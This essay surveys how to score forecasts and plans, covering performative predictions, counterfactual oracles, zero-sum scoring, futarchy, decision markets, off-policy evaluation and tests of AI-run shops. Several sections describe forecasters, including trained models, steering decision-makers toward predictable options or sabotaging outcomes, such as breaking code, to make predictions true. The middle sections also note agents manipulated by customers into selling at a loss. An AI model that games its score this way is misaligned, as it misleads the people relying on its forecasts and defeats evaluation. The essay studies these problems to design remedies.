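Rewarding only true forecasts wouldn't fully solve this. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) describes a bank with three fixed points, where the forecast probability of a run equals the resulting probability, at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Their expected Brier scores are 0.09, 0.24 and 0.09, and lower is better, so even a forecaster restricted to true forecasts has a reason to avoid 0.6. The best score, 0.054, comes from announcing that a run is certain, which makes its actual probability 94.6%.

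A system's record can also improve without any gain in skill. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, offered 201 people a choice between taking two boxes and taking only the second. The first box always held $1, and the second held $3 if an "AI" had predicted that the person would take only that box, but was otherwise empty. There was no AI. One group always got the prediction "both boxes", and the other always got "only the second".

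The accuracy of these fixed predictions rose from 50.7% to 59.2% over five rounds, mainly because people in the first group increasingly took both boxes. Much of this change in behavior may be ordinary learning, since people who keep finding a box empty have good reason to stop relying on it. But an evaluator who saw only the accuracy figures could easily conclude that the system had improved.

### How far the best report can be from the truth

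The bank example is a special case of a model in Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*. If $p^*$ is the chance before publication and $\alpha$ measures the forecast's influence, the chance after publication is

$$f(p) = \alpha p + (1-\alpha)p^*.$$

The bank has $\alpha = 0.8$ and $p^* = 0.5$. Chan proves that if $p^*$ is anything other than 0, 0.5 or 1, no strictly proper rule makes $p^*$ the best report. For example, with $\alpha = 0.25$ and $p^* = 0.7$, the best report under the Brier score is 0.8, which raises the true chance only to 0.725.

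Chan's model also includes audits, with an expected fine that grows as the report moves away from $p^*$. If the expected fine is 4.5 times the squared distance, the best report in this example falls from 0.8 to 0.71. Larger fines bring it closer to 0.7, but it never reaches 0.7 under a proper rule. Chan therefore suggests paying a flat fee and relying on the audit alone. That works only if the auditor can tell how far a report is from the truth, and Chan admits it is unclear how to fine an algorithm. A developer could subtract a penalty during training, but someone would first have to know the right probability.

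Chan also models forecasts that partly defeat themselves. If a newspaper gives a candidate a 90% chance of winning, some supporters may stay home. In Chan's example, publishing a correct forecast of 90% lowers the chance to 64.4%. Chan still counts 90% as the honest report because it was true before publication. By the fixed-point standard, which requires a forecast to match the chance after publication, the right report would be about 78%.

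Oesterheld and colleagues use that standard, and they limit how far a report can be from the chance it produces. Suppose that changing the report by one percentage point never changes the chance by more than $L$ points. If the forecaster maximizes the expected Brier score, then for a yes-or-no question

$$|p - f(p)| \le L\,|p - 0.5|.$$

In their simulations, the error can reach this limit when $L$ is 0.5 or less. If a forecast moves the chance halfway toward itself and a forecast of 51% would be accurate, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting 100%. The true chance is then 75.5%, so the report is off by 24.5 percentage points. Reporting 100% instead of 51% improves the expected Brier score by only 0.005, from 0.250 to 0.245.

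A different proper scoring rule can shrink the error. Oesterheld and colleagues build theirs from convex functions $G$ whose curvature grows exponentially with the probability. With $G(p) = e^{16p}$, the report with the best expected score for the original bank is 0.75, which makes the true chance of a run 0.70. That forecast is nearly accurate, but publishing it makes a run 20 points more likely than publishing the honest forecast of 0.5 would.

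Bringing the report within five points of 0.5 requires a curve like $e^{80p}$. The rule then penalizes a small misreport about 600,000 times as heavily when the true chance is 2/3 as when it is 1/2, so a system trained on it would learn very little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule with such a guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially. The evaluator also needs to know $L$ in advance. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given $L$.

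These results concern a forecaster who knows how readers will react and takes that into account. A system that produces forecasts without factoring in their influence wouldn't misreport for this reason.

### Forecasts for each possible response

A question may have no fixed point, meaning that no forecast would be accurate once published. Boeken and colleagues imagine officials who impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large Covid-19 outbreak is above 50%. If distancing always prevents the outbreak and doing nothing always leads to one, every published forecast is wrong.

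Two *conditional forecasts* solve this, one predicting a large outbreak without distancing and the other predicting no large outbreak with it. Both stay true whatever the officials read, as long as the forecast affects cases only through the officials' decision. If people also read it and stay home on their own, the forecast of a large outbreak without distancing may be wrong. Boeken and colleagues prove that if an evaluator knows only which variables affect which others, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only when the condition blocks every path by which the forecast could affect the outcome.

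A correct answer then exists, but ordinary proper scoring rules still don't reliably reward it. A forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict can warn of terrible jams there. Drivers switch to the more predictable Route B, and nobody checks the forecast for Route A. Decision markets have the same problem. Boeken and colleagues propose two ways to avoid it.

One approach is to pay the forecaster according to how well the decision turns out, plus a small bonus from a proper scoring rule. The decision-maker has to put a value on every outcome and know the smallest difference in expected value between any two options, because a bonus that is too large relative to that difference could tempt the forecaster to steer the choice.

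The other is to penalize only avoidable error. In the bank example, subtracting $f(1-f)$ from the expected Brier score leaves $(p-f)^2$, which is lowest at the honest report of 0.5. The evaluator doesn't know $f$, but can estimate the penalty from $n$ similar banks that receive the same forecast. If $r$ is the share of them that suffer a run, the penalty is

$$(r-p)^2 - \frac{r(1-r)}{n-1}.$$

With two banks, a forecast of 0.5 gets −0.25 if exactly one has a run and +0.25 otherwise, which averages zero. A forecast of 1 averages 0.01. Honesty therefore scores better on average, but the difference is tiny compared with the random variation in each score. Detecting it reliably would take about 5,700 pairs of banks for each forecast. The method also fails if a run on one bank causes a run on the other, because the outcomes have to be independent.

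### Scoring only forecasts that nobody read

An *oracle*, in this literature, is an AI system that does nothing except answer questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a *counterfactual oracle*, which works as follows:

1. The oracle answers a question that a program will be able to settle.
2. A random draw decides whether anyone will see the answer.
3. Usually people will. The system first shuts the oracle down with a reward of zero, and then they read the answer.
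4. Occasionally the system hides the answer for good, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle with a proper score.

The oracle is rewarded only for answers that are kept hidden, so a rewarded answer can't influence anyone. It therefore does best by giving the probability that the event happens if nobody reads the forecast. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains the same result with a diagram in which the real world, where people read the answer, has no effect on the reward.

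A forecast may no longer be true once people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people saw a forecast, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would otherwise earn 6, the trained network forecasts 6, and the company then earns 7.8. A forecast of 10.5 would have come true. During training, the error fell to zero only for forecasts that people didn't see.

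When a warning turns out wrong because people acted on it, the error is often desirable. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating predictions. A health official, for example, would rather know how many measles cases to expect if nobody acts than how many to expect after people respond to the forecast.

The main drawback of hiding answers is lost information. If the system hides one answer in 100, it needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scores, and nobody can use the hidden answers, however urgent they are. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids hiding real answers by having the case where nobody reads the answer happen only in the system's internal model of the world, so the answers are presumably only as good as that model.

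The design fails if people respond to a hidden answer by asking a second oracle the same question. The first oracle can predict this, so it forecasts a world in which people read the second oracle's answer. This would be hard to prevent with today's AI systems, because hiding one answer does little if thousands of other people are asking the same model similar questions.

### Paying forecasters only for beating each other

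In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) proposes asking at least two forecasters and scoring each one by subtracting the average of the others' scores from their own. A forecaster who pushes an event toward certainty makes it easier for everyone to predict, and so gains no advantage.

Suppose the newspaper publishes the average of two forecasts about the original bank. If both forecasters report 1, they score the same. If one switches to the honest forecast of 0.5, the published average is 0.75 and the chance of a run is 0.70. The honest forecast is off by 0.2 and the other by 0.3, so the honest forecaster's expected Brier score is better by 0.05. When both report 0.5, neither can gain by changing.

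Hudson's own results cover conditional forecasts that someone uses to choose an action. Suppose a regulator has two rescue plans, and the chance of a run is 50% under plan A and 75% under plan B. A single honest forecaster gets an expected Brier score of 0.25, because the regulator chooses A. The forecaster can improve the score to 0.1875 by claiming that the chance under A is 80%, which leads the regulator to choose B.

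With two forecasters, the regulator believes the more optimistic forecast for each plan and picks the plan that looks better. If one forecaster gives the false 80% and the other gives the true 50%, the regulator still chooses A, and the dishonest forecaster loses by 0.09. Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster can gain by changing their report, the decision-maker takes the best action and receives true forecasts for it. Among rules that treat all actions, outcomes and forecasters alike, only this kind of zero-sum scoring can guarantee this result.

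Hudson also trained small models in an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes. With ordinary scoring, the models first became more accurate, then learned to steer the decision-maker toward predictable actions while their forecasts across all the actions got worse. Zero-sum scoring prevented this, and it also stopped the steering in models that had already learned it.

The method requires a second forecast, and its scores are useless for measuring skill. Two forecasters who agree both get zero, whether they are excellent or terrible, so an evaluator still needs ordinary Brier scores. The method also leaves forecasts for the rejected plans unscored.

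The proofs assume that all forecasters have the same information. A forecaster who knows much more than their rival about plan B would beat that rival by the widest margin if the regulator chose plan B, so they may have a reason to oversell it.

### Training toward a true forecast

A developer can also keep the scoring rule and change how the system learns. In the simplest version, the system publishes a forecast, observes how often the event happens and uses that frequency as its next forecast. In the bank example, a first forecast of 0.9 makes the chance of a run 0.82, so the next forecast is 0.82, and the one after that is 0.756. The forecasts approach 0.5 and are within one percentage point of it after 17 rounds.

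Treutlein and Hudson study a version for neural networks in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. Training normally calculates how a small change in the forecast would change the score. If that calculation includes the forecast's effect on the bank's customers, each update pushes the forecast away from 0.5. A *stop-gradient* makes the calculation treat the chance of a run as fixed, and the updates then push the forecast toward 0.5.

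The group comparison in GRPO, the training method described earlier, should have a similar effect if all the attempts at a question share one outcome, because an attempt that changes the outcome changes it for the others too. That protection disappears if the developer publishes each attempt to a different group of readers and scores it on what that group does.

This approach needs many similar events and quick results. If each round took 90 days, the 17 rounds would take more than four years.

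The system also has no incentive to reach a good fixed point rather than a bad one. In the bank example with three fixed points, a system that starts at 0.55 ends at 0.1, while one that starts at 0.65 ends at 0.9. If there is no fixed point, the forecasts may never settle. In the Covid example, they would alternate between a 100% and a 0% chance of an outbreak.

Hudson warns that the reward for influence can also return after training, when developers choose among systems by their scores. If a developer tries several systems on live questions about banks, one that always announces that a run is certain will average 0.10 and an honest one 0.25, so the developer will keep the wrong one. Training on past questions can't directly reward influence because the outcomes are already fixed, but Hudson notes that a system trained this way might still use its influence once people start reading its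 forecasts.

### Acting to make a forecast come true

A forecaster can also change an outcome without anyone reading the forecast. Someone who has predicted a bank run can contribute to it by withdrawing their own money. An AI agent that has predicted a late software release might have access to the code and cause a delay by breaking something. If an event would otherwise have a 0.5 chance of happening, predicting it with certainty and then causing it reduces the expected Brier score from 0.25, the best an honest forecast could achieve, to a perfect 0.

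None of these remedies is designed to stop a forecaster from acting to make its prediction come true. Hiding the forecast doesn't help, and Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that an oracle can affect the world only through its answers. Zero-sum scoring could make matters worse, because a forecaster who secretly plans to cause an event knows something the others don't.

There is strong evidence that people already do this for money. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studies a Polymarket contract on whether bitcoin's price will go up over a five-minute window. It compares trading in the contract with trading in bitcoin itself on Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange.

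After the contract launched on February 12, 2026, the imbalance between buying and selling on Binance jumped by about 50% in the last ten seconds of each window. The jump was nearly four times as large when the contract was close to even odds, when a small price change matters most. In those windows, about a quarter of the final price movement reversed within the next ten seconds, whereas a price change caused by real news would normally last.

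Dai and colleagues then selected the 10% of windows with the largest final push relative to normal trading. In 304 of these, the push went against a side the market had given at least a 90% chance of winning. That side lost 34% of the time, compared with 1% in ordinary windows. A forecast of 0.99 for the favored side would have averaged a Brier score of about 0.34 on those contracts, compared with 0.01 on ordinary ones.

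In the windows with large pushes, 821 accounts made $8.2 million over two months, mostly at the expense of small traders. The profit alone proves little because the researchers selected these accounts partly for making money in those windows. Some of the trading could also have been hedging by firms that had sold the contract. But a nearly decided contract leaves little risk to hedge, and a hedger would normally buy gradually as the risk grew.

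The best evidence is a change to Polymarket's settlement rule. On August 14, 2026, Polymarket began settling on the average price over 60 seconds instead of the price at a single moment, so a push in the last ten seconds now moves the settlement price only a sixth as much.

| | Single price (May 20 – August 6) | 60-second average (August 14 – October 31) |
|---|---|---|
| Favorite loses after a large push against it | 27.1% | 2.5% |
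| Favorite loses in an ordinary window | 0.7% | 2.0% |
| Profit of 921 suspected accounts in windows with large pushes | $7.4 million | $8,000 |

The favorites in the table had at least a 90% chance 10 seconds before the close under the old rule and 60 seconds before under the new one. Only 323 of the suspected accounts were still trading after the change, and some of the fall in profit would have happened anyway because the researchers had chosen accounts that did well in the earlier period. But that can't explain why large pushes stopped changing the results.

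A longer window also helps. Polymarket's fifteen-minute contract used the same kind of settlement price, but its launch raised the final trading imbalance by only about 7%, with no detectable reversal. Evaluators who test AI systems on prices can use both protections. But many questions depend on a single act, such as a resignation or a product launch, which an evaluator can't average, so the evaluator has to keep the forecaster away from anything that could cause or prevent it.

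## Judging a plan when only one plan is carried out

An evaluator can protect a forecast from manipulation and still learn nothing about the plans that nobody carried out. Take a firm that is deciding whether to expand. Statisticians describe the choice with two *potential outcomes*: $Y(1)$ is the result if the firm expands and $Y(0)$ is the result if it doesn't. If $A$ is 1 when the firm expands and 0 otherwise, the result that people observe is

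$$Y = A\,Y(1) + (1-A)\,Y(0).$$

The effect of expanding is $Y(1) - Y(0)$, the firm's outcome if it expands minus its outcome if it doesn't, and we can observe only one of the two. If the firm expands and makes a profit, the expansion may have caused the profit, made no difference or made the profit smaller than it would have been. Waiting longer doesn't help, because the outcome of the plan the firm didn't carry out never happens.

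Not knowing how the other plans would have turned out also weakens training. A developer can use one outcome to score four forecasts of the same question, but if the model writes four plans, the firm carries out only one. The developer then gets one reward and has no group average to compare it with.

### Good decisions with bad results

People tend to judge a decision by how it turned out, even when the result was luck. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated this *outcome bias* in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988). In one of their cases, a physician decides to operate on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve the man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In one version of the story the operation succeeds, and in another the patient dies.

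Students rated the physician's thinking as better when the patient lived, even though they knew everything relevant that the physician had known. The students the researchers asked said outcomes shouldn't affect such ratings. In cases about gambling, students also rated a choice more highly when the option the gambler had turned down did badly.

The students were wrong to count the outcome because they already knew the odds, but a reviewer of an AI system's plan often doesn't know them. If the reviewer thinks the plan is equally likely to be a good one that works 70% of the time or a poor one that works 50%, a success raises the probability that it was good to 58%, and a failure lowers it to 38%. Five successes in a row would raise it to 84%, but few organizations carry out the same kind of plan five times. The outcome of one plan therefore deserves some weight, but not much. Reviewers can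 limit the bias by writing down their assessment of a plan before they learn the result.

### When an honest forecast gives bad advice

Even an accurate *conditional forecast* of each option can mislead, though it may seem to fill in the missing outcome.

Suppose the firm expands only when its managers privately learn that demand is strong, which happens half the time. Expansion succeeds 70% of the time when demand is strong and 30% when it is weak. An outsider asked for the chance of success if the firm expands should answer 70%, because the firm will expand only in strong demand. If a new owner reads that number and orders expansion regardless, the chance of success is

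$$0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.5.$$

Statisticians write the first number as $P(\text{success} \mid \text{expand})$ and the second as $P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{expand}))$, where *do* means that someone imposes the action whatever the circumstances. The first is a conditional forecast and the second a causal one. If the firm has a 60% chance of success without expanding, whatever the demand, the new owner would compare 70% with 60% and choose the worst policy available:

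| Policy | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Expand only when demand is strong | 65% |
| Never expand | 60% |
| Always expand | 50% |

Scoring won't expose the mistake. Across the firm's past expansions, a forecast of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21 and a forecast of 0.5 has 0.25, so the evaluator will prefer the forecaster whose forecast misled the owner. Boeken and colleagues avoid this problem in their model of decisions by assuming that no hidden cause affects both the action and the outcome, but here demand affects both. Separate forecasts for strong and weak demand would fix the problem only if the managers share what they know.

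### The argument over futarchy

This distinction is the main point of dispute over *futarchy*, a form of government that the economist Robin Hanson proposed. Voters choose a measure of national welfare, and prediction markets determine the policies. Each proposal has two markets, one forecasting welfare if the government adopts it and the other forecasting welfare if the government rejects it. The government chooses the option with the higher price, and traders in the other market get their money back.

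In 2015, *Prediction Markets are Confounded* raised the objection with an invented example in which a US election result and a nuclear attack both depend on whether Kim Jong-un still leads North Korea. Market prices would then link the election's winner to the attack, even if the winner had no effect on it.

Dynomight (2025) argues in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that the problem remains even if the market makes the decision, so that no official's private knowledge can affect it. In Dynomight's example, coin A lands heads 60% of the time, and coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organizers will flip whichever coin has the higher market price, pay $1 per contract if it lands heads, and refund trades on the other coin.

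Coin A is the better choice, but traders should pay more for the contract on coin B if they expect someone to find out whether coin B always lands heads or always lands tails. If it always lands heads, the contract's price will rise, the organizers will flip the coin, and the contract will pay $1. If it always lands tails, the price will collapse, the organizers won't flip the coin, and early buyers will get a refund.

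Bolton Bailey, a user of the forecasting site Manifold, ran this experiment and arranged to reveal coin B's type 24 hours before the market closed. According to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, coin B's price rose to about 90%. The post describes the setup as an avoidable edge case, partly because real decisions seldom come with a set time when the truth will be revealed. Prices were also right by the time the market closed, so they would have led to the right choice.

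Dynomight's next version removes that comfort. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes at once and an equal chance that the organizers reveal coin B's type. Half the time, then, the market closes first. The organizers flip coin B in all of those cases and in 59% of the others, and it lands heads in 59% of all cases. A contract on it is therefore worth

$$\frac{0.59}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.59} \approx 0.74.$$

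A market that closes early will choose coin B at 74 cents over coin A at 60. That choice is only one percentage point worse, but the error can be larger. If coin B had only a 45% chance of being the always-heads kind, its contract would be worth 62 cents, and the market would still choose it.

In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that prices in both versions are badly biased. He attributes the bias to new information that arrives after traders set prices but before someone decides. To avoid this, he recommends opening a market just before each possible decision, with "wait" as one of the options. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he also recommends letting people with inside information trade. If the firm's managers know that demand is weak and trade on it, the price of success after expansion should fall to 30% before anyone orders the expansion. This is a good solution where practical,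 but a firm may not want to reveal its view of demand to competitors through a public price.

Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that a market would otherwise approve, which is less harmful than randomly adopting bad ones. A reader asked whether the market would have to be conditional on the rejection being random. It would in the firm's case, because a market conditional only on "no expansion" would still mostly reflect weak demand. Out of 100 decisions, the firm would decline to expand about 50 times because demand was weak and 2.5 times at random, so weak demand would account for 95% of the decisions not to expand.

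*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* argues that the bias can arise even when the market makes every decision and nobody has inside information about the choice. For example, traders might believe that the market would approve wasting half a billion dollars on a bronze bull in Times Square only when the economy is strong. They would then expect high welfare after approval and low welfare after rejection, so the market would approve the statue. The market could also reject a useful bailout because approving it would suggest that a crisis was coming. Randomizing 5% of decisions hardly weakens the link between approval and the state of the economy. If the market approves the statue 90% of the time in a strong economy, randomizing lowers that only to 88%.

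The example depends on traders remaining unsure about the economy after seeing each other's prices. Just before the market closes, approval should reveal little that the prices don't already show, which supports Hanson's view. But the price for rejection could stay too low. Traders who bet on it get a refund when the statue goes ahead, so nobody can profit from correcting that price without first changing the decision.

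There is little real-world evidence. The same essay cites a study by Cowgill and Zitzewitz of prediction markets at Ford, where employees traded on whether customers would like new car features if Ford tested them. Features with low and middling market prices did worse than those prices implied. The essay suggests that traders may have treated a decision to test a feature as a sign of its merit. But Ford never showed some of the features to customers and may have reversed those trades, which could also explain the pattern.

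Another defense is to keep the market but change when it pays out. *No, futarchy doesn't have this EDT flaw* proposes canceling all trades 99.9% of the time. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news.) In the remaining 0.1% of cases, the organizers ignore the prices and choose at random. Traders then profit only by predicting the effect of a random decision, so the firm's market would correctly show 50%.

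However, traders have little reason to do research that pays off one time in 1,000. Organizers could partly solve this by running 1,000 markets, letting traders use the same money in all of them, and settling one at random. Random settlement also makes manipulation cheap if officials follow the prices in the canceled markets. *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* gives an example in which random settlement happens 1% of the time and a bad contractor bids up its own price. The contractor wins the contract 79.2% of the time, but its bets count only 0.5% of the time, so it could risk up to 158 times the contract's value and still break even.

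### Paying for honest forecasts of every option

A *decision market* combines conditional forecasts with a stated rule for choosing an action. In 2010 Othman and Sandholm proved that if this decision rule always picks the option that looks best, no scoring rule can ensure that experts in the market do best by reporting their forecasts honestly.

*Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) illustrates the problem with a manager choosing between two software developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right numbers are 70% for A and 80% for B. The market pays experts for improving its forecasts, but it can score only the forecast for the developer who is hired. If the expert reports honestly, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because B's forecast didn't change.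 If the expert raises A's forecast to 70% but falsely lowers B's to 69%, the manager hires A, and the expert is paid for improving A's forecast with no penalty for the false one.

Chen and colleagues restore honesty by giving every option some chance and dividing the score by that chance. If the manager picks option $a$ with probability $d_a$, and $S_a$ is the expert's expected score when the manager picks it, the overall expected score is

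$$\sum_a d_a \times \frac{S_a}{d_a} = \sum_a S_a.$$

The chances cancel, so the expert can't gain by changing them. The table applies this to the two developers, using the expected improvement in the Brier score as the reward.

| Expert's report | Manager always hires the better-looking developer | Manager gives the other developer a 5% chance and weights the scores |
|---|---|---|
| A 70%, B 80% (honest) | 0 | +0.010 |
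| A 70%, B 69% | +0.010 | −0.002 |

They also prove that no scheme of this kind can make honesty strictly best unless every option has some chance.

The price is noise. An option with a 5% chance gets a weight of 20, so its score is zero 19 times out of 20 and twenty times its usual size on the other occasion. If $X$ is the unweighted score and $d$ is the chance of choosing the option, the variance of the weighted score is

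$$\frac{E[X^2]}{d} - (E[X])^2.$$

In the earlier example with even odds, detecting a rival who is always ten points off took 784 questions. If the forecasts are about an option the manager has a 5% chance of choosing, the standard deviation of the score difference rises from 0.10 to 0.45, and the evaluator needs about 15,800 decisions. The manager would choose the option in only about 790 of them. With a 1% chance, the evaluator needs about 79,000 decisions.

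Large weights also mean large payments. If the biggest possible payment before weighting is $1,000 and the manager can afford to pay $20,000, every option must have at least a 5% chance of being chosen. If the draw selects the worse developer, the manager must hire that developer, which Chen and colleagues call "simply not credible behavior". The weights also depend on the exact chances, which a human decision-maker may not know. A program that picks an action by drawing a random number can record them.

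Some later designs reduce the need to gamble. The zero-sum scoring that Hudson proposes lets the decision-maker randomize among only the acceptable options. *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) considers a decision-maker who has a rough measurement of how well each option would do. Experts predict those measurements, and the decision-maker picks the option that looks best. As with other surrogate outcomes, this works only as well as the measurement predicts the final result.

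### Estimating the missing outcome

Outside markets, an evaluator can estimate what a rejected plan would have done by finding cases in which something similar did happen.

#### Randomized trials

If a plan applies to many similar places or people, the organizers can try it on a random half of them. Hidden causes of success, such as strong demand, should then balance out between the two groups. An evaluator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 60% needs about 385 cases in each group. The results can still be misleading if the groups affect each other. For example, mobile vaccination clinics in one county may also prevent measles in a neighboring county that has none, which would make the clinics look less useful than they are.

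#### Staged rollouts

When every county will eventually get the plan, the organizers can randomize the order and compare counties that have it with those still waiting. This is often easier to accept than a trial that leaves half the counties out, but the comparison ends when the last county joins. If the rollout takes a year, it gives little direct evidence about effects after five years. The order has to be random because, if the best-prepared counties go first, the effects of their preparation will be mistaken for effects of the clinics.

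#### Off-policy evaluation

An organization that already makes many small decisions can use its records to test a plan it has never followed. This is called *off-policy evaluation*, and it uses the same weights as the decision market. Let $x_i$ be what the organization knew in case $i$, $a_i$ the action it took and $Y_i$ the result. If the old policy took that action with probability $\mu(a_i \mid x_i)$ and the new plan would take it with probability $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$, the estimated average result of the new plan is

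$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\,Y_i.$$

Suppose a clinic reminds 1,000 patients about a vaccination, choosing at random to text 80% of them and phone 20%. Of the 200 patients it phones, 120 come in. To evaluate a plan of phoning everyone, the clinic gives each phoned patient a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and each texted patient a weight of zero. The estimated share of patients who would come in under that plan is 120 × 5 / 1,000, or 60%. The clinic could use the same records to evaluate a plan of phoning only patients over 65, or hundreds of other plans, without contacting anyone again.

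The method needs the true probabilities. If nurses phoned the patients they expected to come in and the records don't show why, the estimate will be too high, just as the firm's 70% was. It also can't evaluate an action that the old policy never took.

Long plans are especially hard to judge because the weights multiply across steps. If a plan has ten steps and the old policy chose between two actions at random at each step, only about one record in 1,024 will match the whole plan, and that record will get a weight of 1,024. Evaluators can reduce the noise by combining the weights with a model that predicts outcomes, but the estimate for a plan unlike anything in the records will depend mostly on the model.

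#### Synthetic control

When only one state or country adopts a plan, an evaluator can compare it with a *synthetic control*, a weighted blend of places that didn't adopt the plan. The evaluator chooses the weights so that the blend closely matches the adopter's earlier history. Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller (2010) did this for a tobacco-control program that California voters approved in 1988, using a blend of Utah, Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut. By 2000, annual cigarette sales in California were about 26 packs per person lower than in the blend.

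The paper repeated the analysis for 38 other states as if each had adopted the program, to see whether chance could explain the gap. None had as large a gap relative to how closely its blend of other states had matched it beforehand. This is fairly strong evidence that the program had an effect, although something else that affected only California in those years could have contributed. The method would be less convincing for New Mexico's measles response, because outbreaks are so irregular that a good match in earlier years is little help in predicting the next one.

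### Plans with no usable comparison

Some plans allow none of these methods. A peace treaty, a change of national currency or the publication of a powerful AI model's weights happens once and affects nearly everyone at once, so there is no group to leave out or delay, no record of the same choice made at random, and no unaffected place that closely resembles the affected one. A company could release an AI model to a few users first and compare them with people still waiting, but once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them and the company can't take them back.

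Part of a plan can sometimes be tested even when the whole plan can't. A government can't try a currency reform on only some towns, but it can randomize which towns get help exchanging their old notes and so learn whether the help works. The result can help it carry out the reform, but doesn't show whether it should have kept the old currency.

The forecasts attached to the plan can't settle that larger choice, even if inflation falls exactly as predicted. To decide whether it would have fallen anyway, a reviewer has to read and judge an argument about how the economy works.

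## Testing long plans by carrying them out

Experiments on plans that cost less to carry out can show how far to trust a reviewer's judgment of an untested plan. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) paid experts to carry out research ideas that other experts had already rated, then had reviewers rate the results.

### Research ideas before and after execution

The ideas proposed new ways of prompting language models. Human experts had written 19 of them, and a system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24. Each of 43 researchers named preferred topics, received a random idea from one of those topics, and had three months to run the experiments and write a short paper. They could change details such as the dataset, but not the method. Neither the researchers nor the reviewers knew whether an idea came from a person or AI. All scores run from 1 to 10.

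| Source of idea | Effectiveness, before | Effectiveness, after | Overall, before | Overall, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 4.83 | 4.78 | 4.60 | 3.97 |
| AI | 6.00 | 4.13 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas initially scored well above the human ideas, but their scores fell significantly more on every measure once the ideas were carried out. It is less clear whether they ended up worse than the human ideas. Si and colleagues had registered that comparison in advance, and the difference in overall scores could be chance (p = 0.175). Treating all 181 reviews as independent gives p = 0.01, but this overstates the evidence because each paper had four or five reviews.

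Before execution, reviewers often assumed that a method would work. Afterwards they could see the results, and they also noticed missing comparisons and high computing costs. One AI idea relied on a dataset that doesn't exist. Six others called for human ratings, which the researchers replaced with automatic ones to save money. With those six excluded, the AI ideas' scores still fell more than the human ideas' scores.

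The early ratings predicted the later ones poorly, which is the most worrying result for anyone who has to judge plans by reading them. The correlation between an idea's overall score before and after execution was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. With so few ideas, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.57 and 0.32. Both scores are also opinions, and noise in either one weakens the correlation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far weaker than current models, so the comparison between AI and people is out of date, but the doubt about expert ratings depends less on the model.

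This kind of evidence is expensive. The researchers earned $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus and worked an average of 103 hours, so each project cost about $2,660. All 43 projects cost about $114,000, not counting computing and reviews.

### AI advice for Kenyan businesses

An earlier experiment measured financial results rather than opinions. For *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024) recruited 640 small business owners in Kenya and randomly gave half of them an adviser built on GPT-4. Those owners used it through WhatsApp between May and November 2023, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*.

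The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable average effect on revenue and profit. High performers did about 15% better with the adviser and low performers about 8% worse. If the two groups were the same size, the average would be a gain of about 3.5%, which is hard to detect when small firms' profits vary so much.

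Otis and colleagues found that the two groups asked similar questions and got similar advice, but differed in which advice they chose and how they carried it out. The trial therefore measured the adviser and the owner together. Judging the advice alone would require telling owners which recommendation to follow, much as Si and colleagues told researchers which idea to execute.

### Agents that run real businesses

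When an AI agent carries out its own plan, the result no longer depends on a human owner. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, and employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire the agent. By December the shop was profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic had changed both the model and its tools, so the profit doesn't show which change helped.

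People can also read a single run in opposite ways. In April 2026 Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner on the shop, put an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge of a Stockholm café with a budget of $21,000. By May 12 the café had taken in $5,700 and spent over $16,000. In *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*, Landymore (2026) wrote that the agent was driving the café out of business. Three days later, PYMNTS published *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). A new café has large setup costs, so its first month can't show whether it will make money.

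The results of such a test also depend on the customers. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) mentions an AI-run vending machine that went bankrupt after *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its stock. The episode was a useful test of security, but it is a poor guide to the profits the agent would make with ordinary customers.

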